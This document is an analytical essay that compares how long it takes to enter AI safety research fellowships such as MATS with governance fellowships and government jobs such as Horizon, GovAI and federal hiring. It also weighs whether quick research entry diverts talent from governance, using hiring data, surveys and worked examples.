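| Horizon, 2026 | about 280 to 370 | 21 months to 3 years | unpublished | typically three years' work or a PhD | $113,000 a year | number of applicants; share in government |
| GovAI London, winter 2027 | 190 | within 21 months for about 60% | about 0.45% | none | £12,000 for 12 weeks | share in government |

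Some of these figures vary between adverts. Opportunities for Youth's *Launch Your AI Career with the Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists an earlier deadline of 26 April for Anthropic's July cohort, which would make the wait 85 days.

The gaps in the table are typical of the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes including MATS, Anthropic's and Horizon's, found that none had published a comparison group and only two had published the response rate behind their results. BlueDot Impact is unusual in giving a time limit. It reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. Better evidence may exist in private. In a reply to the audit, someone from MATS said that Coefficient Giving had investigated its impact in detail and never released the results.

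### The wait for one successful application

Horizon and GovAI have the two longest waits. Both are private organisations that don't have to follow civil service rules when they choose fellows. They set their own dates, which can move a lot, as GovAI's did in Washington.

Technical posts in government don't seem to take much longer to fill than others. FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog's own timeframes, OIG finds* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) took 105.4 days on average to fill 45 IT management posts in fiscal year 2024, against a goal of 94.6 days on OPM's dashboard. GAO blamed expert interview panels, reviews of qualifications and sometimes several rounds of interviews. If so, these steps added perhaps a week and a half, though GAO's inspector general also doubted its time-to-hire records.

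The government's reforms can't save much time either. OPM has told agencies that they have been too cautious about using AI in recruitment, but its target is still an average hiring time of 80 days, according to Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026). Reaching that target would save an applicant three weeks. The 2025 hiring plan also added four essay questions for jobs at GS-5 and above, including one on how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders. That question may put some people off, but answering all four probably takes less time than the 20 to 25 hours one MATS applicant spent choosing nine mentors and answering their questions.

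The comparison makes the civil service look faster than it is in one way, because Joel, the policy graduate, must first wait for someone to advertise a suitable job, while a MATS applicant knows there will be another cohort. However, Joel has a job at the end of his 91 days. A MATS fellow who finds an employer immediately after the ten-week programme still needs at least twice as long to get a job.

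### Where a gap of years can come from

The time between deciding on a career and starting a first job has four parts:

time to first job = preparation + failed applications + wait for the successful one + time in fellowships

Successful applicants wait between two and about six months on six of the seven routes, and no more than about a year on the seventh, Horizon. A gap of several years must therefore come mostly from the other parts of the entry process, and a proposed cause must lengthen one of those parts to explain it.

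The number of application rounds each year can make one route slower than the other. MATS now has three, about four months apart on average. Horizon has one, with deadlines on 28 August 2025 and, according to Rutgers (2026), 30 August 2026. Suppose an applicant has a 25% chance of getting in each time she applies to either programme. On average, she will be rejected three times first, because the expected number of failures before a success is (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *p* is the chance of success. Three rejections would delay her by about a year at MATS and three years at Horizon.

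The 25% acceptance rate is high for MATS and a guess for Horizon, which doesn't publish its rate. Few people would apply to only one programme, and someone rejected by Horizon can try TechCongress, IAPS or GovAI in the meantime. But research applicants have more places to try, and research programmes will produce perhaps four or five times as many finishers in 2026 as governance fellowships.

### Openings and mentors

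The fall in federal hiring is the clearest case of too few openings causing delay. Suppose Joel had a 10% chance with each application before 2025. Twelve applications would have given him a 72% chance of at least one offer. If 55% fewer jobs attract the same number of applicants, his chance with each application falls to 4.5%, and his chance of at least one offer from twelve falls to 42%.

Agencies have also added a step before the official count of days begins. An October 2025 order requires a strategic hiring committee in each agency to approve every vacancy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). Approval may take weeks, and jobs the committee rejects never appear in the time-to-hire figures.

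GovAI's experience suggests that adding places would not solve the problem. It more than doubled its seasonal fellows in 2025, but applications almost doubled too, so its acceptance rate rose only from about 0.37% to 0.45%. Even after the cuts, federal agencies hired about fifty times as many people in a year as will finish research programmes in 2026. But almost none of those jobs involved AI policy, and nobody publishes how many of the AI policy jobs were open to beginners.

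Acceptance rates can also mislead about how advanced an applicant has to be. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places GovAI a level below Horizon, IAPS and TechCongress, and GovAI's very low acceptance rate partly reflects how many people apply.

A shortage of mentors should make research slower to enter, so it can't explain why people think research is quick. It can help explain why so many research applicants fail, a problem described by the employers John Teichman interviewed for MATS. But the shortage seems to limit MATS less than it used to. In winter 2023–24, 20 mentors took 63 fellows, about three each, according to MATS (2024). By summer 2026, MATS had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. Many other research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, so organisers must also be turning people away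 because they doubt the applicants.

### Degrees, experience and knowledge of government

The federal pay scale is the strongest evidence for the idea that credentials slow people down, because under it a new PhD cannot get a GS-12 job until she has worked for a year. Horizon sets its own rules, but it also sorts applicants by experience and typically expects senior fellows to have led a good deal of work, according to Opportunity Desk (2026).

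According to the Congressional Research Service, however, federal agencies generally can't require a degree for competitive-service jobs, except for scientific, technical or professional posts that need one. A person without a degree can often qualify through experience, which takes longer but pays a salary.

Research programmes, by contrast, have hardly any formal requirements but strong informal ones. No advert strictly required a publication record, but MATS found that it was the most consistent signal across several cohorts of applicants. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, after mentorship and research support, more than 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to an alignment career (MATS, 2024).

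Knowledge of how government works is harder to get in advance. The MATS (2026) advert for the autumn cohort welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they reason well and show promise, but asks policy applicants for good writing, technical literacy and familiarity with "governmental processes". A mathematician can show promise at home, but it is much harder to learn how a department clears a regulation without working in or near one.

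However, the government hires many outsiders. The Partnership for Public Service found that, by June 2026, the government had hired people into jobs similar to those of 20,557 federal employees who had accepted the administration's offer of paid leave in return for resigning. MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that about 63% of the new hires had never worked for the federal government. The replacements started 1.4 grades lower on average than the people who left.

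Those jobs included thousands of customer service posts at the tax agency, so the 63% may be much too high for policy work. Still, the figures fit the idea that agencies hire people without inside knowledge at a junior grade and let them acquire it there. If so, the need for inside knowledge delays senior policy work more than it delays a first job. Horizon also places engineers with no policy background after about three months of part-time training.

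### Clearance and citizenship

A Top Secret clearance could add about 100 days to Joel's wait if he needed it before starting. By comparison, GovAI's fellows wait 190 days without any clearance.

Britain's residence rules are better evidence of a years-long delay, since they can keep a foreign researcher at the AI Security Institute from seeing classified material until long after she starts, though her salary still begins on time.

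Applicants can't overcome a citizenship barrier by preparing better or applying more often. An Indian or Brazilian policy graduate normally can't get a competitive-service job in Washington at all, so average entry times leave her out. Nationality also affects research, since Anthropic doesn't sponsor its fellows' visas. But MATS does arrange visas, so citizenship may explain why some people choose research even where it doesn't explain how long they wait.

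### Pay and grants for beginners

Low pay does not seem to explain why entry to governance is slower. Horizon paid its 2026 fellows $113,000 a year, nearly twice the MATS rate of $5,000 a month, but has the longest wait in the table. GovAI pays London fellows about a third of Anthropic's stipend and has no trouble attracting applicants.

Pay matters more when employers need people who have other offers. The UK institute tops up its researchers' salaries and still finds recruiting difficult. This suggests that low pay leaves posts empty, which hurts the government but should help the remaining applicants. Slow hiring makes the problem worse. According to FedScoop, the Government Accountability Office's inspector general warned that candidates may take other jobs while waiting for the office to decide.

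Grant money for beginners is a more plausible explanation for the difference. Donors fund most of the fellowships that support newcomers doing research before they have a job, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* estimates that AI safety talent programmes have received at least $70 million. That is probably too low, since the audit also reports that Kairos has just raised $50 million and BlueDot $35 million. Joel has much less support available, because the Presidential Management Fellows Program has closed and Horizon places junior fellows only in think tanks.

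MATS fellows in the Winter 2023–24 programme rated funding as more of an obstacle at the end than at the start, while mentorship was one of the obstacles that shrank most. A stipend lets fellows start getting paid sooner, but when it runs out they still need an employer or another grant.

In its survey of early alumni, MATS (2024) found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend, and alumni feedback led MATS to cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour that winter. The survey can't show how many able people never applied because they couldn't afford the risk. Funding doesn't guarantee a fast route, since Horizon also has generous donors and is slow.

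### Hiring people after watching them work

Anthropic's fellowship is the best example of a trial that speeds up hiring, as the company offers many of its fellows a job after four months. The Harvard study of public-sector fellowships also supports the idea that trials speed up hiring.

The UK institute counts against this explanation because it has no trial period and could plausibly have someone at work ten weeks after the deadline. An employer that can test for a skill in a few hours doesn't need to watch someone for four months. Trials help most when applicants have little to show, but they take longer than direct hiring. A Horizon fellow who impresses her host for a full year starts her first job at least 21 months after applying.

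Federal agencies also have ways to judge people by their work. Many run their own internships and can often convert interns into permanent staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Since May 2025, agencies filling ordinary vacancies may not rank applicants by their self-ratings unless OPM permits it. If agencies comply, Joel's next application may depend on a test of his skills. The change should help him if he is good, but it adds a step.

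### What the UK institute and Horizon isolate

The UK institute is a government employer that avoids many of the usual hiring rules. Its speed shows that a government can hire researchers in months, but it changed several things at once by getting exceptions from open competition, raising pay and choosing work that employers can test. Its quick route also mainly serves people who have already prepared. In his reply to the audit, the MATS representative ranked a full-time offer from the institute as more prestigious than a place at MATS.

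British graduates wait roughly a year for the Fast Stream, compared with ten weeks for a researcher. The exceptions don't explain the whole gap, because the Fast Stream, like Horizon, recruits once a year, and much of the wait comes from that calendar. A single advertised policy job in a British department would be a fairer comparison.

American agencies also have exceptions but don't always use them. In fiscal year 2024, 26% of federal hiring managers didn't know what hiring flexibilities they had, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024). Telling them might help a manager who has a vacancy and a good candidate in mind, but it wouldn't help a candidate who has too little experience for the grade.

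Horizon takes nine to twelve months to start paying people, even though it removes open competition and the need for a salary from the host's budget. Those two obstacles therefore probably don't cause most of the delay. Horizon's advantage is that people start at a higher level.

A new PhD who wants GS-12-level work could get a GS-11 job in about three months, work for a year and qualify for GS-12 about 15 months after first applying, not counting the time a new application or promotion would take. Through Horizon, she might be doing similar work after nine to twelve months. That is at least three to six months sooner, but she would give up at least six months of pay and experience in the GS-11 job. Horizon therefore mostly shortens the preparation stage, where the federal grades add the most time.

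### The years nobody counts

Part of the gap in entry times between research and governance may come from where people start counting. The "one to two years" estimate for research usually starts when someone who can already program, or who has a PhD, turns to AI safety. People who call public service slow may be counting a policy degree and several years in junior posts.

The supposed entry time leaves out graduate study, which may take about as long on average. Of the early MATS alumni who answered its survey, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. If a master's takes one to two years and a PhD four to six, they had spent an average of 1.2 to 2 years on graduate study. This average leaves out years in software jobs, and some alumni may have finished degrees after MATS.

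Many applicants are also well qualified. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, while the share with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. The accompanying summary says instead that applicants are becoming less formally qualified, possibly because of the summer 2026 cohort, in which only 8% had a doctorate. But the percentages for that cohort add up to just 75%, so MATS probably lacks data for a quarter of its applicants, many of whom could have doctorates.

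Counting from the first degree can reverse the order of the two paths. Suppose Ruth, the engineer who started her job at a nonprofit in March 2024, graduated in June 2018 and wrote software until she decided to change careers. She entered alignment research five years and nine months after graduating. Joel spends two years on his master's and 91 days on his application, so he reaches the Department of Commerce after two years and three months. His figure assumes that his first application succeeds, while Ruth's includes a rejection.

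Ruth's software years should not all be counted as training for alignment, though. She might have needed only one of them, and she earned a salary throughout. Some people enter the field very early. One ERA fellow in summer 2026 was still an undergraduate in mathematics at Oxford, according to ERA. She had already worked on AI control with Redwood Research, had mentors at the UK institute and was due to work at MIRI, an AI safety research institute. The MATS applicant from Virginia had just finished a three-year degree and had three papers. Both had unusual amounts of research experience for their age, which a count of years understates.

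In winter 2023–24, 48% of MATS fellows were still studying for a degree, and only 10% already had a PhD. Much of the research intake is therefore young, and their preparation overlaps with education that many of them would have wanted anyway.

Earlier study and work have to be counted for governance too, including Joel's master's degree and the three years that Horizon typically asks of fellows without a PhD. IAPS has taken former senior officials with decades of experience. Federal age figures cover all government employees, most of whom joined long ago, so they don't show how old people are when they enter. None of the fellowships compared here appears to publish its fellows' ages, and neither Horizon nor GovAI publishes a breakdown of degrees like MATS's. If their fellows arrive with as many years of study and work as MATS's do, counting those years lengthens both paths but doesn't change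 the gap between them.

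## Do quick research jobs draw people away from governance?

Some people who work on AI policy suspect that technical programmes pull in able newcomers whom governance needs more. If quick entry to research causes this, the effect is diversion. The argument for it makes four claims:

1. Many of the same people could do either kind of work.
2. Quick entry and well-known programmes sway their choice towards research.
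3. Governance employers therefore leave posts empty or fill them with weaker candidates.
4. Governance loses more than research gains.

The argument depends on all four. Governance loses nothing when a gifted programmer who would have made a poor legislative aide joins a research team. It also loses nothing when a policy graduate joins one, if someone equally good takes the job she would have had. Parts of the argument came up in two public debates, one in 2024 about MATS and one in 2025 about training programmes in general.

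### What MATS fellows wanted in 2024

MATS held a career fair with 12 organisations during its winter 2023–24 programme. Beforehand, it asked its 63 fellows which organisations they most wanted to see there. The top three among the 23 who replied were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

A reader who works in AI policy found this striking, and thought most fellows would do more good at the British or American government institutes, at METR or in new organisations. The reader thought MATS had partly shaped the fellows' ambitions through its choice of applicants and mentors. ERA, by comparison, had set aside two-thirds of its places for governance and technical governance (technical work that serves policy, such as developing ways to check that companies obey a rule). The reader wanted MATS to consider a similar balance, partly because AI companies can attract and pay technical people far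 more easily than governments can.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the fellows had come to do technical work. About 44% of the cohort worked on interpretability and another 17% on overseeing or controlling AI systems, and AI companies have some of the leading teams in both fields. MATS had also struggled to find governance mentors. Only one of the seven it approached for summer 2023 was interested, and it had little success for winter 2023–24. For the next two programmes, it approached 25 researchers, asked them to spread the word, and heard from seven more who were interested. Kidd thought that GovAI, IAPS, Horizon and others were already using most of the available people, and that some governance researchers might want to keep their distance from the alignment community in Berkeley.

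He also guessed that governance jobs came with worse pay, benefits and working conditions than equally useful jobs at AI companies. People might choose on those grounds without thinking about what happens when many others do the same. He suspected that some newcomers wanted to solve alignment themselves and saw policy work as leaving the problem to someone else. This resembles the diversion argument, but the causes are pay, status and temperament. Neither he nor the reader mentioned how long it takes to get a job.

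The survey is weak evidence for either side. It covered about a third of the cohort, and a fellow might want to meet Anthropic's staff at a fair without planning to work there. MATS ran it during the programme, so it can't show whether fellows arrived with these preferences or picked them up from their mentors. Technical posts at METR and the UK institute are research jobs, so a fellow who chose METR over OpenAI still wouldn't have entered governance. Much of the dispute was about which employers researchers should join.

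MATS has made more room for governance since then. It had four governance mentors in summer 2024. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 12 streams on policy and governance and more than 30 on empirical research. Some streams appear under several tracks. For example, Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman's stream is also listed under systems security because it covers how to check whether the use of computing power complies with policy, especially international agreements.

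The governance track also looks for different people. Strong candidates in past cohorts have had backgrounds in law, economics, history or journalism as well as computer science, according to MATS's *Policy and Governance*. Participants write policy memos and comments on draft regulations for readers such as regulators and the staff of government AI institutes. One stream studies how Congress can keep overseeing an executive branch that uses AI to work much faster. A historian who joins that stream was unlikely to become an interpretability researcher, so in such cases MATS is probably adding to the supply of governance researchers.

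### Could the same people do both?

MATS's application form gives a rough idea of how many people consider both paths. In summer 2026, applicants could tick any of five tracks. Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,683 ticked the empirical track, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. 584 people ticked at least one of the two governance tracks (policy and strategy, and technical governance), according to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (2026).

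Those two groups add up to 2,267, which is 64 more than the number of applicants, so at least 64 people ticked both kinds of track. At most 584 did, because only 584 ticked a governance track. That means between 3% and 27% of applicants were open to both, and MATS could work out the exact figure from its records. The other 1,619 people, nearly three-quarters, ticked no governance track, although doing so took only a click. Some may have worried that ticking both would make them look unfocused. People who prefer governance are also more likely to apply to GovAI, so MATS applicants don't represent everyone who is choosing between the two paths.

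The range matters because research programmes are large. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States, and most of those couldn't take an ordinary federal job. If 3% to 27% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships in 2026 would consider governance, and half of them have the right citizenship for the government jobs they want, that leaves about 30 to 340 people. Thirty would hardly matter, but 340 would be more than half of the governance intake, which *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts in the mid-hundreds. Only some of these people would have chosen governance if research had taken longer to enter.

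MATS's scoring offers some evidence on ability as well as interest. For governance applicants, MATS kept the mark for research skills but replaced the mark for technical execution with one for analytical communication. It then checked how well each mark predicted which applicants the streams would rank. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the better research mark 79% of the time and the better communication mark 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The streams ranked none of the 91 applicants with low research marks.

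Research ability seems to matter for governance research too, which supports the claim that the same people could do either. The evidence is partly circular, though, because MATS used scores like these to decide who reached the streams, and applicants with low marks had little chance to prove the scores wrong. The scores also don't measure who would be good at government work. A senator's adviser needs political timing and good relations with the other party's staff, and MATS doesn't test for either.

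### Does speed sway the choice?

The 2025 debate was more about visibility than speed. Christopher Clay, who later compiled the data on 647 fellows, argued that AI safety training is built for researchers. He had finished a selective fellowship for school leavers, then spent six months unsuccessfully applying to others. He pointed out that few full-time fellowships were meant for people who didn't want to do research.

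Clay thought this had several effects. Research fellowships reject people who would be better at other work. Someone at the 94th percentile as a researcher might narrowly miss out on a fellowship but be at the 99th percentile in government or advocacy. Because fellowships are the most visible way in, newcomers also take them as a sign of what the field wants. Thousands of people apply to them each year, while very few write directly to possible employers in other areas. Employers then treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, even for jobs that involve no research. For a management job, he said, a former MATS fellow would look more committed than an experienced manager with an MBA.

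Clay based this on about 30 hours of research and on conversations with people in the field, many of whom agreed with him. He rated his confidence as medium at best.

Some readers disagreed about the managers. One, who had done a lot of hiring, would choose the former researcher, arguing that a researcher can learn to manage people but a manager without technical training can't easily learn to judge technical priorities. A former civil servant who teaches university mathematics agreed, having once taught maths to non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out. Neither was describing jobs such as congressional adviser or campaign organiser, where employers may value political judgement more than mathematics.

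The reader with hiring experience also thought plenty of people were already working to train newcomers for government and policy. This reader set a low bar for proof of commitment but partly agreed with Clay, since employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. The reader had hired four people whose commitment was less obvious, and thought the team might have missed two or three of them if whoever read their CVs hadn't recognised what made them stand out.

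Clay's essay is weaker evidence than it first seems that technical research draws people away from governance, because he counts programmes that train policy researchers, such as GovAI's main track, as research. He thinks the field is short of advocates, managers and government staff. If he is right, GovAI may draw people away from those jobs just as MATS does.

Programmes have since started to fill the gap. Someone from the bootcamp ML4Good replied that it had created a governance version for people who don't want to be researchers. GovAI opened its applied track in summer 2026, and in the autumn MATS added a track for people who want to start or run organisations. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* explains that there are more promising ideas than managers to lead them.

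None of this shows that speed decides anyone's choice. No published survey seems to cover why newcomers chose research over governance, or whether they would have chosen differently if the waits had been equal. Some people do see governance as slow, such as the Horizon accelerator participant quoted by the La Follette School, who had expected a policy career to take years but chose one anyway. Many of GovAI's applicants also chose governance despite the long wait for a first stipend there.

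Speed could still matter to people who might get several offers, because the offers arrive at different times. For winter 2027, GovAI planned to decide in October, MATS in early to mid-November and IAPS by early December. Horizon made most of its 2026 offers by the end of November. Suppose a software engineer applies to MATS and IAPS and slightly prefers IAPS. MATS makes her an offer on 10 November and asks for an answer within days, as it did in the summer. She accepts because she can't know whether IAPS will take her. If she had preferred GovAI, she would have had its answer before the MATS offer. Governance programmes could prevent this by deciding a few weeks earlier, without shortening the whole process.

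In one documented case, the MATS fellow from the University of Virginia gave up a master's in machine learning rather than a path into governance.

### Long queues and hard-to-fill posts

GovAI has about 220 applications for every place, which suggests that far more people want to do governance work than there are places for them. If research were drawing people away from governance, governance programmes should be short of applicants. Making research jobs slower to enter would add applicants without adding places.

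But a job can attract many applicants and still have few suitable ones. Suppose a Senate committee needs someone who understands both how companies test AI models and how a bill gets through committee. It receives 300 applications, but only four applicants have both kinds of knowledge. Two of them take research jobs at AI companies before the committee makes its offer, and a third chooses a think tank. If the fourth turns the job down, the post may stay empty. Losing two people to research made a real difference, even though 300 had applied.

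Diversion is therefore most likely to do harm when it involves the few people with rare combinations of skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* mentions unpublished data suggesting that governance is short of people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and of experienced political operators. Research programmes could plausibly cause some of the first shortage, but they are unlikely to cause the second, because someone who has lobbied in Washington for 15 years is unlikely to join a programme like MATS.

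The evidence on what governance employers need is thin. The most thorough public account that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found dates from 2023, when think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies wanted people who could develop their own research agenda. Its reviewer, who had been in the field for four months, was least certain about governance. The sources on both technical and governance work come from a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS.

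No governance employer appears to have published how many candidates turned down its offers and took research jobs instead. Without that figure, employers and donors can't tell whether posts stay empty because of research programmes, low pay, slow hiring or overly strict hiring standards. Overly strict standards are a real possibility, since some employers in the field would rather leave a post empty than risk the wrong hire.

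### Counting people on each side

Head counts could show whether governance is falling behind. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates staff in full-time equivalents, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The table also includes the fellowship estimates from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, estimated in 2022 | 300 | 100 |
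| Staff, estimated in 2025 | 600 | 500 |
| Trend in staff numbers | 21% a year | about 30% a year |
| People finishing fellowships in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | mid-hundreds |

The non-technical side has grown faster, which is the opposite of what people would expect if research were depriving it of people. It might have grown even faster without competition from research, but the totals can't show whether it would have.

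The growth rates are rough. Going from 300 to 600 in three years means growth of about 26% a year, and going from 100 to 500 means about 71%. Both are above the trend figures, by a much wider margin on the non-technical side, partly because the 2025 count includes more organisations than the 2022 count. The trend figures are also calculated as if every organisation had always had its current number of staff, so they miss growth inside organisations. For example, they include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded.

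The label "non-technical" also covers much more than governance. The table of organisations behind the 2025 estimate lists 489 people, in these categories:

| Category | Staff | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 223 | EU AI Office, GovAI, policy staff at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Research | 161 | CSET, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence |
| Advocacy | 79 | Pause AI, The Future Society |
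| Forecasting, whistleblower support and a watchdog | 26 | Epoch AI |

The research category includes 15 staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The technical list includes 20 people at MATS and 18 at Constellation, although running a fellowship isn't research. A governance researcher at GovAI counts as non-technical, which fits the definitions used here.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* leaves out most government staff. It lists 50 people at the EU AI Office, 25 non-technical staff at the UK institute and 10 at the American one. These 85 people make up about a sixth of its non-technical total. It counts another 50 UK staff as technical but all 10 Americans as non-technical, even though testing AI models is technical work. It omits RAND, IAPS, Horizon's fellows and congressional staff, as well as civil servants who work on AI rules part-time in places such as trade ministries.

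The list may undercount staff even at the organisations it includes. The 2025 count lists 75 people at the UK institute, while the institute gives a figure of about 250 in a later advert, though some of the difference is growth. A reader who compared the old and new estimates thought the current one might also be too low, by a factor of 1.5 to 2. We therefore can't tell from the figures of 600 and 500 how many people work on AI governance, let alone whether there are enough.

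The fellowship figures have similar gaps. The governance estimate covers only programmes within the community concerned with existential risk, so it leaves out graduates who join the British Fast Stream or take an ordinary job in a ministry. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also warns that "research" in some of its sources includes legal and policy research as well as technical work, so a MATS fellow in the governance track could be counted under either research or governance.

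If the number of technical staff grows by 21% from 600, there will be about 126 new posts in a year for at least 2,000 people finishing fellowships. On the non-technical side, 30% growth from 500 would create 150 posts for perhaps 500 people. That is about 16 fellows for each new research post and three for each non-technical one. Both ratios are too high, because staff also leave, some fellows return to their degrees, and about one in five do more than one fellowship. AI companies may also employ more safety researchers than the count shows. But even with four times as many research posts, most fellows would not get one in the year they finish.

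Getting a fellowship quickly therefore doesn't mean getting a research job quickly. Many people who choose research because the first stipend comes soon will be looking for work a year later, with more technical knowledge. Governance employers who want technical people could recruit them. Whether that happens depends on how long these people keep applying for research jobs before they try something else, and nobody has published figures on that either.

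### People who have moved between the two

Several well-known researchers have moved towards governance. Paul Christiano left the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical alignment research, for the US AI Safety Institute. MIRI also changed direction. About 10 people there worked on the mathematical theory of AI agents until that work ended in 2024, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists five people there under advocacy. Two MATS alumni, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, were exploring technical governance at MIRI in 2024. MATS lists Thiergart as a mentor for a winter 2027 stream on securing the infrastructure that advanced AI runs on.

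Richard Ngo seems to have moved from governance to theory. MATS supported him as a governance mentor in winter 2022–23, and he now has a stream in its theory track.

These moves suggest that diversion can be temporary. Someone who joins a government institute after three years of alignment research arrives late but brings expertise that the institute could hardly have taught her. Moving from policy to research may be harder, if the readers who defended technical managers are right that technical skills are difficult to pick up later. Starting in research may therefore keep both paths open for an undecided person with a technical degree. But it won't teach her how an agency clears a regulation, and she might have to start in a junior job if she moves to policy.

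All of these people were established enough for others to notice when they moved. An ordinary MATS fellow who later takes a job in a state legislature doesn't get that attention. Coding each job in Clay's profiles of 647 fellows as research or governance could show how often such moves happen.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Even if research does take people from governance, that isn't necessarily bad. For one person, the net loss from choosing research is:

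net loss = *g* × (her value in governance − the next candidate's) − *r* × (her value in research − the next candidate's)

Here *g* is her chance of getting a governance job if she tries for one, and *r* is her chance of getting a research job. The next candidate is whoever would get the job if she didn't take it. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise, includes this replacement.

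Suppose Nadia has a 30% chance of getting a governance job, where she would contribute 10 points of value a year and the next candidate would contribute 4. If she chose research instead, governance would lose an average of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points a year. She has a 50% chance of getting a research job, where she would contribute 8 points a year and the next candidate would contribute 7, so research would gain an average of 0.5. Her choice would result in a net loss of 1.3 points a year. But if the next governance candidate would contribute 9 points, governance would lose only 0.3, and her choice would result in a net gain of 0.2.

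The numbers are invented, but the example shows that people who disagree about diversion need to settle how much worse the next candidate would be. Research employers turn away many capable people, which suggests that their next candidate is often nearly as good. In governance, the gap is probably wide for jobs that need both technical and political knowledge, and narrow for a junior analyst job with hundreds of similar applicants. Diversion is therefore more of a concern in the case of a machine learning engineer with experience in a parliament than in Joel's.

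Leaders in the field tend to think policy skills are scarcer. Clay cites a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who most wanted to recruit people with skills in leadership, policy and media. That survey covered the whole movement, which also works on global health and animal welfare, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that the results may not apply to AI safety.

On the other side, a Google DeepMind employee in the 2024 debate, who admitted to being biased, argued that whoever builds very advanced AI needs an excellent alignment team and that some research requires access to a company's own models. Research can also serve governance directly. Kidd noted that MATS had long supported tests of AI models for dangerous abilities, and regulators can use those tests.

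The comparison also depends on when the important decisions are made. In the advert for its governance track, MATS argues that decisions made in the next 6 to 12 months will shape AI oversight for years. If that is right, someone whose policy job starts in two years will be too late to influence those decisions, and might contribute more in the meantime by writing a technical memo that an official can use. If the important decisions are five or ten years away, a slow start in government matters much less, and a person who starts now would be senior enough by then to influence them.

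### What a proper test would need

Programmes could test whether quick research jobs draw people away from governance by asking all applicants, before they make a choice, which other jobs and fellowships they have applied for and what they would do if every programme rejected them. MATS's application form shows which of its tracks people want, but not whether a rejected applicant would turn to a ministry, a software company or another research fellowship.

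Researchers would then need a comparison group, and the 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 would serve here too, because MATS found its selection to be noisy. If getting a place in research draws people away from governance, a larger share of the waiting list than of those admitted should be in governance jobs a few years later.

One cohort is too small to show whether quick research jobs draw people away from governance. If about 15% of both groups ended up in governance, chance alone could produce a gap of 11 percentage points between 126 people with offers and 63 without, so a real effect of 5 points could not be distinguished from chance. Five rounds of the same size would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points, so several programmes would have to pool their records. A lottery for the last few places, among applicants whom reviewers can't separate, would make the comparison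 fairer, because the people who got in would be no stronger on average than those who didn't.

Even that test would measure the effect of a research place rather than the effect of its speed. To isolate speed, researchers need cases where the wait changes and everything else stays roughly the same. GovAI provided one such case when it roughly doubled the wait for its Washington applicants between summer 2026 and summer 2027. If more of the people it accepts drop out to take research offers, speed probably matters, although GovAI's rivals may have changed their pay and dates too.

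Governance employers would have to supply the rest of the data. For each post, they could record how many applicants met the requirements, who turned down an offer and where they went instead, and how well the person hired performed. Following people for at least five years would also include those like Christiano, who start in research and move into government later.
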